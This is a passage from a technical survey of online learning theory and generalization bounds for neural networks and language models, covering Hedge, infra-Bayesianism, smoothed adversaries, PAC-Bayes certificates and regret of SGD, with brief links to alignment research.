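With this reduction, a learner that makes at most 100 mistakes on perfect data may make about 32,000 more mistakes than the best rule over a million rounds of imperfect data. Daniely and colleagues apply the reduction to their networks. In the example with five relevant directions and 10^13 tokens, their mistake bound of 170 million becomes a regret bound of about 1.4% of all tokens, and the more careful figure of 32 billion becomes about 15%. Daniely and colleagues also assume, unusually, that a target network produces the correct labels and that the opponent alters some of them, because networks can express almost anything. Regret is then the number of mistakes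 minus the number of altered labels.

The regret bound is smaller when the best rule makes few mistakes. Attias and colleagues prove a bound of order √(*L\** *M* log *T*) + *M* log *T*, where *L\** is the number of mistakes the best rule makes. If that rule makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds and *M* is 100, the bound is roughly 2,600 extra mistakes, ignoring constants.

Capacity still matters without realizability. *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) proves that, for any number of labels, a class is agnostically learnable online exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Exact thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, so they remain unlearnable in this setting.

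Low regret can mean little. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a post that introduces the work of AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, gives the example of a sequence of coin flips with one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. A Bayesian learner that assumes the flips are independent tosses of a biased coin estimates the bias from past frequencies. At the end of each block, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next block contains only the other side.

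If the learner always predicts the more probable side, it is wrong for the first third of every block. Its overall error rate at any time is between about a third and a half, even though the sequence follows a simple pattern. Its regret is still close to zero, because always predicting heads or always predicting tails does no better.

### Requiring only part of the truth

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a framework in which a hypothesis needs to describe only part of the world correctly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy presented it as a way to handle non-realizability in reinforcement learning, where a learner chooses actions and receives rewards.

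Their reason for wanting it is computational. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which they wrote as Diffractor and Vanessa, argues that a learner cannot use a hypothesis that is harder to compute than the learner itself. The world contains the learner, and possibly other agents that are more complex, so no usable hypothesis describes the world exactly. Kosoy said in the interview that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity."

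A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubted that a learner needs to simulate the truth. Suppose each input is a network of points and lines, and the label is either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other or the size of the largest group with no two points joined. Both numbers are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner that can choose its inputs can present *n* points that are all joined to each other. The first rule gives *n* and the second gives 1, so a single label reveals which rule is true. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that it seems extremely unlikely that a class people can write down and a learner can learn would also contain an exact description of the universe.

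In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of the property "every other bit is a 0". The corresponding set contains every distribution over bit sequences with this property, whatever the other bits are. The true distribution only has to be in the set. The learner evaluates an action using the worst distribution in the set, which gives a lower bound on what it can expect.

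The post on Bayesianism illustrates the difference with a bet. Omega, an opponent who predicts people well, asks one of two yes/no questions. The answer to each is "yes" with probability 1/2. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who believes that his answer cannot affect the truth, considers the bet favourable and accepts. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so Omega can ask him one that he gets wrong with probability 3/4. His expected loss is 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has no fixed belief about how Omega picks the question. She declines because, for any answer she might give, she expects to lose money under some distribution in her set.

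The framework uses worst-case reasoning within each hypothesis but places an ordinary prior over many hypotheses. This lets a learner avoid absurdly timid plans, such as always preparing for a stroke in the next few seconds. A hypothesis can include an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and a learner that comes to believe that hypothesis will plan using that limit.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a later paper by Appel and Kosoy, proves regret bounds for this kind of learner. In one of its examples, a hypothesis recommends one action in each situation and predicts only what follows from that action. This requires much less than a complete model of the environment, but the guarantee is correspondingly narrow. A learner that has discovered the zeros in every second place may still be wrong about all the other bits. The prior must also contain a hypothesis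 that is both true and useful, which is a milder form of realizability. These results concern idealized learners, not networks trained with SGD.

### A count for a large language model

We can estimate these bounds for a large network with simple arithmetic, which does not come from any paper. A network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each is one of 2^(1.28 × 10^11) rules. Suppose that in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, the network goes through 15 trillion tokens once and predicts each token before learning from it.

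If some setting of the weights predicted every token correctly, the best possible learner would make at most 1.28 × 10^11 mistakes, or 0.85% of the tokens. (Halving also works with many labels. After a mistake only the rules that named the correct token remain, and they were at most half of the total, because another token had at least as many votes.)

Text has no such perfect setting, so Hedge is more relevant. With every setting as an expert, its regret bound √((*T*/2) ln *N*) is about 8.2 × 10^11 tokens, or 5.4% of the total. If the best setting is wrong on half of all tokens, Hedge is wrong on at most 55.4% of them on average. The guarantee is stronger for log loss, where a Bayesian average over all settings, with equal priors, loses at most 0.0085 bits per token more than the best setting on any text.

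Although these bounds count every setting of 8 billion weights, they are all non-vacuous because there are 1,875 tokens per weight. With 20 tokens per weight, the mistake bound would be 80% and the Hedge bound 53%.

If the network instead keeps learning from its users, the same class has a mistake bound of 128 billion and a Hedge bound of about 211 million on one million examples of feedback. Both are vacuous because they exceed the number of examples. The Hedge bound falls to 10% of the number of examples only when there are 4.4 trillion. A better prior could help, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. If 2^(10^11) settings computed the true function, the Bayesian mistake bound would fall from 128 billion to 28 billion. That is still vacuous for one million examples, so a useful bound would need a prior that gives the true function a far higher probability.

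However, nobody can run these learners, because for every token they would have to evaluate all the settings, whose number has about 38.5 billion digits. Even a perfect training procedure, which finds the best-fitting rule for any data set in a single step, would not make online learning tractable against an unrestricted opponent, even for a finite class. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren proved this in a 2016 theorem, which *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) cites.

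The reduction with lists of mistakes has the same difficulty. Attias and colleagues shorten it by discarding every sequence of labels that no rule in the class could produce. After *t* rounds, at most about *t*^*d* sequences remain, where *d* is the VC dimension. Over *T* rounds, the method has to check whether any rule fits a given set of labels about *T*^(*d*+1) times. For *d* = 10 and a million rounds, that is 10^66 checks. They also show that a learner cannot save much computation by refitting rarely. If it can search for the best-fitting rule only *Q* times, with *Q* well below √*T*, its regret can be of order *T*/*Q*, even for a class of Littlestone dimension 1. At the scale of pretraining, then, the lack of a practical algorithm that achieves these bounds is a bigger obstacle than their size.

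### An opponent who cannot aim exactly

The infinite mistake bound for threshold rules requires an opponent who can place every input inside a shrinking gap, and a little randomness in the inputs makes this impossible. *Online Learning* (2011) brought the idea of adding randomness to learning theory from the analysis of algorithms, where some methods are slow only on very rare inputs.

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) uses the form that has become standard. In each round the opponent chooses a probability distribution, and the input is drawn at random from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that no region of the input space is more than 1/σ times as likely as under the uniform distribution. The opponent has to use the uniform distribution when σ = 1, but can confine the inputs to any 1% of the space when σ = 0.01. It still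 sees all previous rounds and can adapt the next distribution and the labels to them.

For thresholds between 0 and 1, the gap is about a millionth wide after 20 halvings, so an opponent with σ = 0.01 can land a point in it with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

The same fact gives a regret bound when no threshold is perfect. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge with a grid of a million evenly spaced thresholds as its experts has regret of at most 263 mistakes against the best of them. The best threshold overall may lie between two grid points, but it differs from its neighbour on the grid only on inputs in one cell, which is a millionth wide. A 0.01-smooth opponent puts, on average, at most one of the 10,000 inputs in any given cell.

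This isn't quite enough, because the cell is chosen in hindsight, and the opponent may have tried to fill one with inputs. Haghtalab and colleagues handle this by comparing the inputs to uniform random draws. Any draw from a σ-smooth distribution behaves like one picked from a batch of uniform draws whose size is 1/σ times a logarithmic factor. With high probability, all 10,000 inputs are therefore among some 14 million uniform draws. These are spread evenly enough that no cell contains more than a few dozen. The total regret is then about 300 mistakes, or 3%, for thresholds of unlimited precision.

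Every class of finite VC dimension *d* has a similar grid, a finite list of representatives such that each rule in the class differs from one of them only on a small region. The regret is at most of the order of √(*Td* ln(*T*/(*d*σ))), plus a smaller term, regardless of the Littlestone dimension. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound.

Smoothness helps less with networks than with thresholds. It makes the numerical precision of the weights irrelevant, but a large network still has a large VC dimension. If the VC dimension were 8 billion, the bound for σ = 0.01 would be about 8% over 15 trillion tokens, ignoring constants, and again vacuous on a million examples.

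Smoothness also depends on the reference distribution. A colour image with 32 × 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits. If only one in 2^10,000 such images looks like a photograph, then photographs are smooth relative to the uniform distribution only with σ at most 2^−10,000, and the factor ln(1/σ) is at least about 7,000.

Later work therefore replaces the uniform distribution with another fixed distribution, called the base measure. Ordinary inputs are smooth relative to a base measure that resembles them, as long as later conditions make no kind of input more than 1/σ times as frequent as it is under the base measure. But most efficient methods need to draw samples from the base measure, and Voitovych and colleagues write that any particular choice of it is often hard to justify. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (2026), which studies log loss,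 calls the assumption of a known base measure "quite restrictive".

Voitovych and colleagues do without it. In every round, their learner gives each past input a random number that rewards or penalizes one of its two possible labels, then finds the rule that best fits the altered data. The noise stops a single label from changing the prediction drastically. This takes one optimization per round, which is at least close to what practitioners can do approximately. The regret is about *d*√(*T*/σ), and when the base measure is unknown, no learner can improve the dependence on *T* or σ. A small σ increases this bound much more than it increases the logarithmic one. With *d* equal to 8 billion, the bound exceeds the number of rounds until *T* passes 6.4 × 10^19/σ.

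In high dimensions, σ can be tiny even for very regular data. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bell-shaped distribution whose center is unknown. For a single base measure to cover all the possible centers, σ must shrink exponentially with the number of dimensions. They propose giving the learner a simulator instead, a program that generates data roughly like the real data, and mention language models as evidence that good simulators exist. If the simulator can continue any given history, the regret is on the order of √(*dT*(1 + KL)), where KL measures how far the simulator's probabilities are from the true ones over the whole sequence.

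The total KL divergence usually grows with time. If the simulator's error adds 0.01 per round, the total after *T* rounds is 0.01·*T* and the regret bound is about 0.1·√*d* per round, which is 10% for *d* = 1 and a vacuous 100% for *d* = 100. The framework also assumes that the process generating the inputs and the correct labels are fixed in advance, so neither can react to the learner.

None of these models fits deliberate attacks well. Someone who wants a network to fail will search for one exact input and submit it. That choice is σ-smooth only if the input already has probability at least σ under the base measure, and the probability of a long prompt that nobody has written before is practically zero. Noise in a camera or other sensor makes the attacker's input somewhat less exact, as in the original smoothed analysis, where random noise slightly perturbs the worst input, but typed text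 reaches the network exactly as the attacker wrote it.

### Guarantees that ignore the network's capacity

Some guarantees hold on every sequence and don't depend on how many weights the network has. They treat the trained network as a black box and apply only to a simple procedure run on top of it.

Hedge is one such procedure when its experts are whole models. Suppose a company uses Hedge to choose among 1,000 trained networks. Over a million rounds, the expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best network by at most 1,858, or less than 0.2% of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 1.9%. The networks can be any size and can keep learning, because the bound depends only on the number of networks and rounds. With a million networks, the bound over a million rounds would still be only 0.26%.

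The guarantee is relative to the 1,000 networks, so if all of them fail on the same kind of input, Hedge fails on it too. The guarantee also requires that Hedge receive the correct label after every round.

Conformal prediction outputs a range instead of a single answer. The range should contain the truth with a chosen frequency, say 90%, so the method limits how often the range misses. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published adaptive conformal inference, a version that maintains the chosen frequency as the data change.

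A simple variant shows why this works. A network predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and the system reports that number plus or minus a width *q*. After each miss, when the actual stay falls outside the reported range, *q* grows by 0.9η. After each hit, it shrinks by 0.1η. The total change in *q* is therefore η times the difference between the actual number of misses and the intended number, which is 10% of patients. *q* cannot drift far, because a miss is impossible when *q* exceeds the network's largest possible error and a hit is impossible when *q* is negative. If the network is never off by more than 30 days and η is half a day, the share of misses over 10,000 patients is within 0.61 percentage points of 10%. The proof makes no other assumption about the patients or the network.

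But a useless method can also satisfy this guarantee. A system that gives a range containing every possible value nine times out of ten, and an empty range the tenth time, has exactly 90% coverage. The guarantee doesn't limit the width of the ranges, and the misses may all fall on one group of patients or in one month.

*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) generalizes the argument. The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which changing the learner's parameters increases the loss fastest, and the rate of that increase. A learner is in gradient equilibrium if the average of its gradients over time tends to zero. For squared error, this means that the average prediction approaches the average outcome, and for the loss used for conformal ranges, it means that coverage approaches its target.

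Angelopoulos and colleagues use it to correct an existing model's predictions. The system adds a correction to every forecast and, once the outcome is known, moves the correction by a fixed fraction of the remaining error. With one correction per group, the average error in each group tends to zero. They test this on the length of hospital stays in Boston, with patients grouped by ethnicity and marital status.

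Low regret would not ensure that the bias vanishes. A forecaster that is always too high by exactly one standard deviation of the outcomes has the same average squared error as the best constant forecast, so its regret against that forecast is zero, but its bias never goes away. Conversely, when Angelopoulos and colleagues ran gradient descent with a constant step size in a small experiment with random data, the bias vanished but the regret per round did not.

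The underlying identity even applies to the weights of a deep network. If each step subtracts η times the current gradient, then the average gradient over *T* steps equals the starting weights minus the final weights, divided by η*T*. If the weights stay bounded, this average tends to zero as *T* grows, whatever the data and however large the network. But we can infer little about the network's errors from a zero average gradient. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, the weights could circle around a poor local minimum, a point where every small change increases the loss, with an average loss far above the lowest possible.

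## Tests of capacity-based bounds on trained networks

Most bounds for networks so far depend on the capacity of the hypothesis class, meaning how many labelings its rules can produce. Experiments on trained networks can check whether capacity predicts the networks' errors. Nearly all of these experiments assume independent samples and compare a network's error on its training data with its error on new data from the same source.

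### Networks that fit random labels

In the best-known experiment, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016) trained standard image classifiers on the true labels and then on random labels, with the same images, architecture and training settings. The random labels were unrelated to the images, so a network could fit them only by memorizing them.

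The networks easily memorized random labels. On CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, a version of the Inception network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on both true and random labels. On new photos, it was right 85.75% of the time after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, which is about as good as guessing. On ImageNet, with over a million photos in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and got 0.11% of new photos right. Networks could even fit random labels when pure noise replaced the images.

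The two CIFAR10 networks belong to the same class and have the same training error, so a bound that depends only on the class and the training error is the same for both. It must be at least about 90% to hold for the network that memorized, which makes it useless for the one that generalized.

VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both have this problem. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best rule in a class can match random labels on a given set of inputs. The experiment measures Rademacher complexity almost directly, and the result is close to 1, the highest possible value.

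Practitioners often restrict networks during training, for example by weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such restrictions explain why networks generalize. When they switched off both weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the photos), accuracy on new photos fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. With weight decay on, Inception could still fit random labels, although an older network, AlexNet, could not.

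They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* weights can give any labels to *n* inputs of *d* numbers each, so about 103,000 weights are enough for the CIFAR10 training set.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Researchers responded with bounds that depend on the trained weights, usually through norms, which measure how large the weights are or how far training has moved them. Such a bound can distinguish a network that generalizes from one that memorizes.

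In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether capacity-based bounds fall with the test error as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on *m* examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and stopped each run once the network classified 99% of the examples correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly as *m*^−0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as *m*^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by almost two thirds and increase the bounds by a factor of about 4.8 or more.

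The bounds divide a product of norms by √*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples. The product grows faster than √*m*, so the bounds get larger as data are added. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as *m*^0.4. The product of the layers' spectral norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input, grew in proportion to *m*. These results are for training on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Older bounds based on the number of weights are also vacuous, but they shrink as data are added because the number of weights stays fixed.

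Capacity-based bounds can exceed a network's test error by many orders of magnitude. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed a recent norm-based bound for a CIFAR10 network with a test error of 5.84% and obtained 3.8 × 10^21%.

### Why uniform convergence can fail

Norm-based bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error and true error are close for every rule in the class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example where uniform convergence fails to give a useful bound even when the class is narrowed as far as possible, to only the classifiers that training produces on the data in question.

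Each input has two parts. The first is a signal made up of a few numbers, which are the same for every input with label +1 and have the opposite sign for label −1. The second is random noise in *D* other coordinates, where *D* is much larger than the number of training examples. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, adds up the results and uses the sum as the weights of a linear classifier. This is the same as taking one gradient step per example, starting from zero.

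With the scales that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the signal adds 4 to an input's score for the correct label. A new input's noise adds almost nothing, because it is unrelated to the noise stored in the weights. With 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, the classifier misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs. But the weights include each training input's own noise, which adds about 32 to that input's score, for a total of about 36.

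Reversing the signs of all the noise coordinates in a training input changes the noise's contribution to −32 and lowers the score to about −28. The classifier misclassifies every input altered this way. But the altered training set is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

A uniform convergence bound may ignore a small fraction of the possible training sets, say 5%. On the rest, it has to cover the difference between true error and measured error for every classifier in the class. The possible training sets form pairs, each set the reversal of the other. Ignoring at least one set from every pair would mean ignoring at least half of all the sets, so some pair remains. The classifier trained on one set of that pair has a true error near zero but misclassifies every example in the other set. The bound must therefore be close to 100%, even if every classifier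 in the class is accurate.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions on two spheres with a common center and radii of 1 and 1.1, and each point's label identified its sphere. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons on *m* points, with *m* up to 65,536, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√*m*. They then moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these new points, although it had not been trained to do so. Its decision boundary lies between the spheres almost everywhere, but near each training point it bends far enough to leave the nearest point on the other sphere on the wrong side.

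*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats Nagarajan and Kolter's caveat that uniform convergence may still work if training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. Their argument also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training error and true error in both directions. Most PAC-Bayes bounds (discussed below) limit only one direction, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that these bounds also fail in their examples.

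These results are consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability, because that theorem concerns learning under every possible distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence may still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

### A theorem about bounds of the usual form

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum, Shafer and Weinberger, ICLR 2024) proves a more general result about bounds computed only from the training set and the learned rule, including those based on margins or norms. No such bound is uniformly tight in the overparameterized setting, where uniformly tight means close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all data distributions. Overparameterized roughly means that the class can fit many more labels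 than the training set contains.

Suppose a class can label a million inputs in every possible way, coin flips determine the true labels, and the training set contains 1,000 of the inputs. One learner has the true labels built in and outputs them, so its error is zero. Another learner copies the 1,000 training labels and flips its own coins for the rest, so its error is about 50%. In both cases, the learned rule looks like a random labeling that fits the 1,000 training examples, so a bound that uses only the training set and the learned rule must be about 50% for both learners.

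A bound may also use knowledge of the training algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues prove that no such bound can be tight on all distributions if the algorithm learns well on certain ones. A bound can still be tight for particular networks on particular data if it is allowed to be loose elsewhere.

### Certificates that beat the trivial value

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") depend on the probability assigned to the learned rule before the data arrive, rather than on the size of the class of rules. In the compression version, rules with shorter descriptions get higher prior probability. If a rule takes *C* bits to write down in a code fixed beforehand, its true error exceeds its error on *n* training examples by at most about √(0.69·*C*/(2*n*)), plus a small term for the confidence level. With 60,000 examples, the square-root term is 7.6 percentage points for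 a 1,000-bit description and 961 points for the 16 million bits of an uncompressed network with a million 16-bit weights.

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a PAC-Bayes bound to limit the error of networks with many more weights than training examples. They divided the MNIST digits into two groups, trained a network to tell the groups apart, and looked for the most random noise they could add to its weights without spoiling its predictions. Weights that tolerate noise can be specified less precisely, so their description is shorter. The bound on the error was about 16%, while the measured error was about 3% and guessing would give 50%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was above 100%, so it distinguishes learning from memorizing. However, the bound applies to a network that draws new noise for each prediction, not to the network that SGD found.

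In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues certified an upper bound on the loss of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights. They trained it in a restricted way that let them describe the trained model very briefly. The bound was about 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for a uniform guess among all tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) state in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* that compression of this kind makes the model substantially worse.

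It is easier to prove an error bound for a fine-tuned model, because only the change to the existing model has to be described. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. During this type of fine-tuning, the model tries to solve problems and a program rewards correct answers.

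They first trained a "teacher" by adding an ordinary adapter, a set of extra weights, to the model. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher with a tiny adapter of 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. For mathematics, this adapter takes up 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. With 456,285 training problems, a description of that length adds about 7.7 percentage points to the error bound. Estimating the training accuracy from a sample of problems and answers adds roughly another three.

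In the four domains tested (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries), the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy, but 9 to 51 points above the original Qwen model's accuracy, the natural threshold for a nontrivial bound here. The certificate covers only the student, which kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance. The teacher's adapter had a compressed size on average 14,796 times larger than the student's. At that size, the penalty the bound subtracts from measured accuracy in mathematics would be more than 900 points.

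These certificates also require the original model to be independent of the training problems. This is hard to verify because several of the data sets are public and may have been in Qwen's pretraining data.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, kept the weights of Gemini 2.0 Flash fixed and optimized only the prompt for recognizing hate speech. Their prior was the probability that a language model gives to the prompt, so short, natural prompts added little to the bound. Their tightest bound on the error was 46.8%, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?". The measured error was 11.2%, and a coin flip would have an error of 50%. A longer prompt chosen purely for accuracy had a bound of 163%.

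The 46.8% figure appears to be miscalculated. It matches the formula that Madras and colleagues quote only without the factor of 2 in the last term. With that factor, the bound is about 61%, which is worse than a coin flip. But the formula is an approximation, and solving the underlying inequality exactly gives about 37%, so the bound for the prompt is still non-vacuous.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal certify upper bounds on the loss of frozen language models by counting internal features instead of weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites the model's activity at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, the bound is 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for a uniform guess. The bound includes the loss measured with the autoencoder in place (about 6.4 bits), a term for replacing the original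 activity (0.5 bits) and a term for selecting features (6.5 bits). For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for a uniform guess and a measured loss of 7.37. The bounds apply to the original models, although the losses are measured on the versions with the autoencoder.

Most of the bound's feature-selection term comes from a loose count. The selection for Gemma-2B includes about 16,000 of the dictionary's 16,384 features, so listing the roughly 400 left out would identify it with a much shorter description. This change lowers the bound to about 9.3 bits for both models.

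Bazinet and colleagues also bound the original network's error by comparing it with a simpler surrogate network. If the surrogate is wrong on at most 20% of inputs and the two networks disagree on at most 15%, the original is wrong on at most 35%. These figures are close to their result for the CIFAR10 network with a compressed surrogate. They measure the disagreement on inputs that the original network was not trained on, which need no labels.

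Their best surrogate lowers the bound to 17.36% on CIFAR10, where the measured error is 5.84%, and to 1.79% on MNIST, where the measured error is 0.50%. Random guessing would give an error of 90% on both. But they trained that surrogate on a random part of the data and tested it on the rest, so the guarantee on its error comes from an ordinary held-out test.

### Comparison with an ordinary test

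A held-out test evaluates a finished network on data that played no part in its training. A network with true failure rate *p* passes *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So if a network passes all *n* trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, or 0.1% for 3,000 trials. For tests with some failures, Bazinet and colleagues give the exact binomial formula, which no other bound can improve on.

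The size of the network does not affect the calculation, because the test data had no influence on the choice of network. If someone uses the same data to choose among 1,000 finished networks, the bound for a chosen network with no failures rises from 3/*n* to about 10/*n*. Capacity terms are a larger correction of the same kind, because training chooses among a vast number of possible networks.

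The table shows how far each guarantee is from the measured value. The figures for ordinary tests are calculated at the same confidence levels, for test sets of 10,000 images, 4,096 problems, 160 messages or 70,000 text samples.

| System | Certificate | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network (Bazinet and colleagues) | 1.3 points | 0.2 points |
| CIFAR10 network (Bazinet and colleagues) | 11.5 points | 0.6 points |
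| Qwen3.5-4B student (Zhu and colleagues) | 6 to 11 points | 2.4 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, best prompt (Madras and colleagues) | 36 points | 4 points |
| GPT-2 Small (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal) | 7.5 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Gemma-2B (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal) | 7.2 bits | 0.1 bits |

The ordinary test is better in every row, and it would work just as well for Zhu and colleagues' teacher. They would have to set aside less than 1% of their mathematics problems. Certificates from training data are useful mainly when labels are too scarce to set any aside.

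Neither approach can certify that failures are very rare from only a few trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million independent trials without a failure.

Both guarantees also apply only to data from the same source. To certify a student in a new domain, Zhu and colleagues used labeled problems from that domain. This is an ordinary test, with no penalty for the description. In nine of twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's accuracy. But for the student trained on database queries, the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was four points below the original model's.

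### Do these bounds explain deep learning?

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that a simple test of the frozen model would give a tighter bound, but they defend their certificate as an explanation of why the model generalizes.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of the 2024 work on GPT-2, argues more broadly in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds already explain the behaviour that people find puzzling in deep networks. In his view, a learner whose class can fit anything can still predict well, as long as it prefers simple rules when they fit the data. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias, and it also exists outside deep learning. For example, a polynomial with very many terms can fit pure noise, but with a penalty on the higher powers, it still predicts well on data with a simple pattern.

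Dziugaite and Roy's error bound handles the random-label experiment well. It is well below 50% for the network that learned from true labels and above 100% for the one that memorized random labels, even though both networks come from the same class.

It is less convincing as an explanation of the networks people use. Nagarajan and Kolter raised the main objection in 2019. In their linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with very few weights and a good bound. That bound does not fully explain why the original classifier works with the noise still in it, and they prove that no uniform convergence bound can do so in this example. Many of the certificates above likewise cover a noisy, compressed or rounded version of the network. For the original CIFAR10 network, the best certificate is about three times the measured error.

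Compression bounds also take it as given that the trained network has a short description. Why SGD finds such networks needs a separate explanation.

### What carries over to mistake bounds

The negative results also apply to mistake bounds, because the Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension. A class that is too rich for a useful VC bound is therefore too rich for a useful mistake bound. Suppose a learner predicts random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR10 photos one at a time. It will get about 45,000 wrong, since each label is equally likely to be any of ten. But the random-label experiment showed that some setting of the Inception network's weights fits all the labels, so the sequence is realizable. The mistake bound for this class therefore cannot be much below 45,000, even when the opponent uses ordinary photos and has no control over their order.

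The lower bound on mistakes grows with the size of the network. The networks that Zhang and colleagues constructed can give *n* inputs any labels with 2*n* + *d* exact weights, so an opponent can force roughly one mistake for every two weights in networks of this kind.

The positive results do not extend to inputs that an opponent selects, because the certificates assume independent samples. For example, a certificate that Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier errs on fewer than one random input in 10,000 would be true, but an opponent who knows the training set can make the classifier fail every time by reversing the noise. A certificate also stops applying if the network's weights change after the test.

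The description length behind a compression certificate can also be used to bound regret in the online game. Hedge can give each expert a starting weight equal to its prior probability. If it is tuned for descriptions of *C* bits, its expected regret over *T* rounds against any expert with such a description is at most about √((*T*/2)·0.69·*C*). For the 7,726-bit mathematics adapter and 456,285 rounds, this bound is about 35,000 more mistakes than the expert makes, or 7.7% of the rounds, which is the same percentage that the certificate adds for description length.

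This holds even on an adversarial sequence, but no computer could run all the experts. Low regret also means little if every expert predicts badly.

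## Regret of the training methods in use

None of the upper bounds for deep networks covers SGD, the method people use in practice. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, nevertheless claimed in a 2018 online discussion of his research agenda that SGD on networks achieves a regret bound in practice, and wrote that all the evidence so far was consistent with this. In a 2021 post, *low stakes alignment*, he conceded that the bound is proven only for convex losses. He still thought it reasonable to expect a similar bound for networks, but said he would revise this view if experiments gave evidence against it. One of his alignment arguments relies on the claim, but experiments can test the claim separately from that argument.

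### The convex proof and the step that fails

A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. A bowl-shaped loss is convex, but one with several valleys is not.

Suppose that in round *t* the learner has weights *w*_t and the loss function is *f*_t, with gradient *g*_t at those weights. The learner then moves to *w*_(t+1) = *w*_t − η*g*_t, where η is the step size. Let *u* be the comparator, any fixed setting of the weights. Multiplying out the squared distance to *u* gives

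‖*w*_(t+1) − *u*‖² = ‖*w*_t − *u*‖² − 2η *g*_t·(*w*_t − *u*) + η²‖*g*_t‖².

When we add this up over *T* rounds, all the distances cancel except the first and the last, and the last is never negative. If the first distance is *D* and no gradient is longer than *G*, then

Σ *g*_t·(*w*_t − *u*) ≤ *D*²/(2η) + η*G*²*T*/2.

The best step size is η = *D*/(*G*√*T*), which makes the right-hand side *DG*√*T*.

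Nothing so far depends on the shape of the loss, so this much is true of deep networks too. The last step needs the inequality

*f*_t(*w*_t) − *f*_t(*u*) ≤ *g*_t·(*w*_t − *u*).

A convex function satisfies it because its graph lies above every tangent. The regret is then at most *DG*√*T* on every sequence, even if an opponent picks each loss after seeing the current weights. *Fully Unconstrained Online Learning* (Cutkosky and Mhammedi, 2024) describes this bound as optimal and nearly matches it with an algorithm that doesn't need to know *D* or *G*. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. With *D* = 100 and *G* = 1, the regret over a million rounds is at most 100,000, or 0.1 per round.

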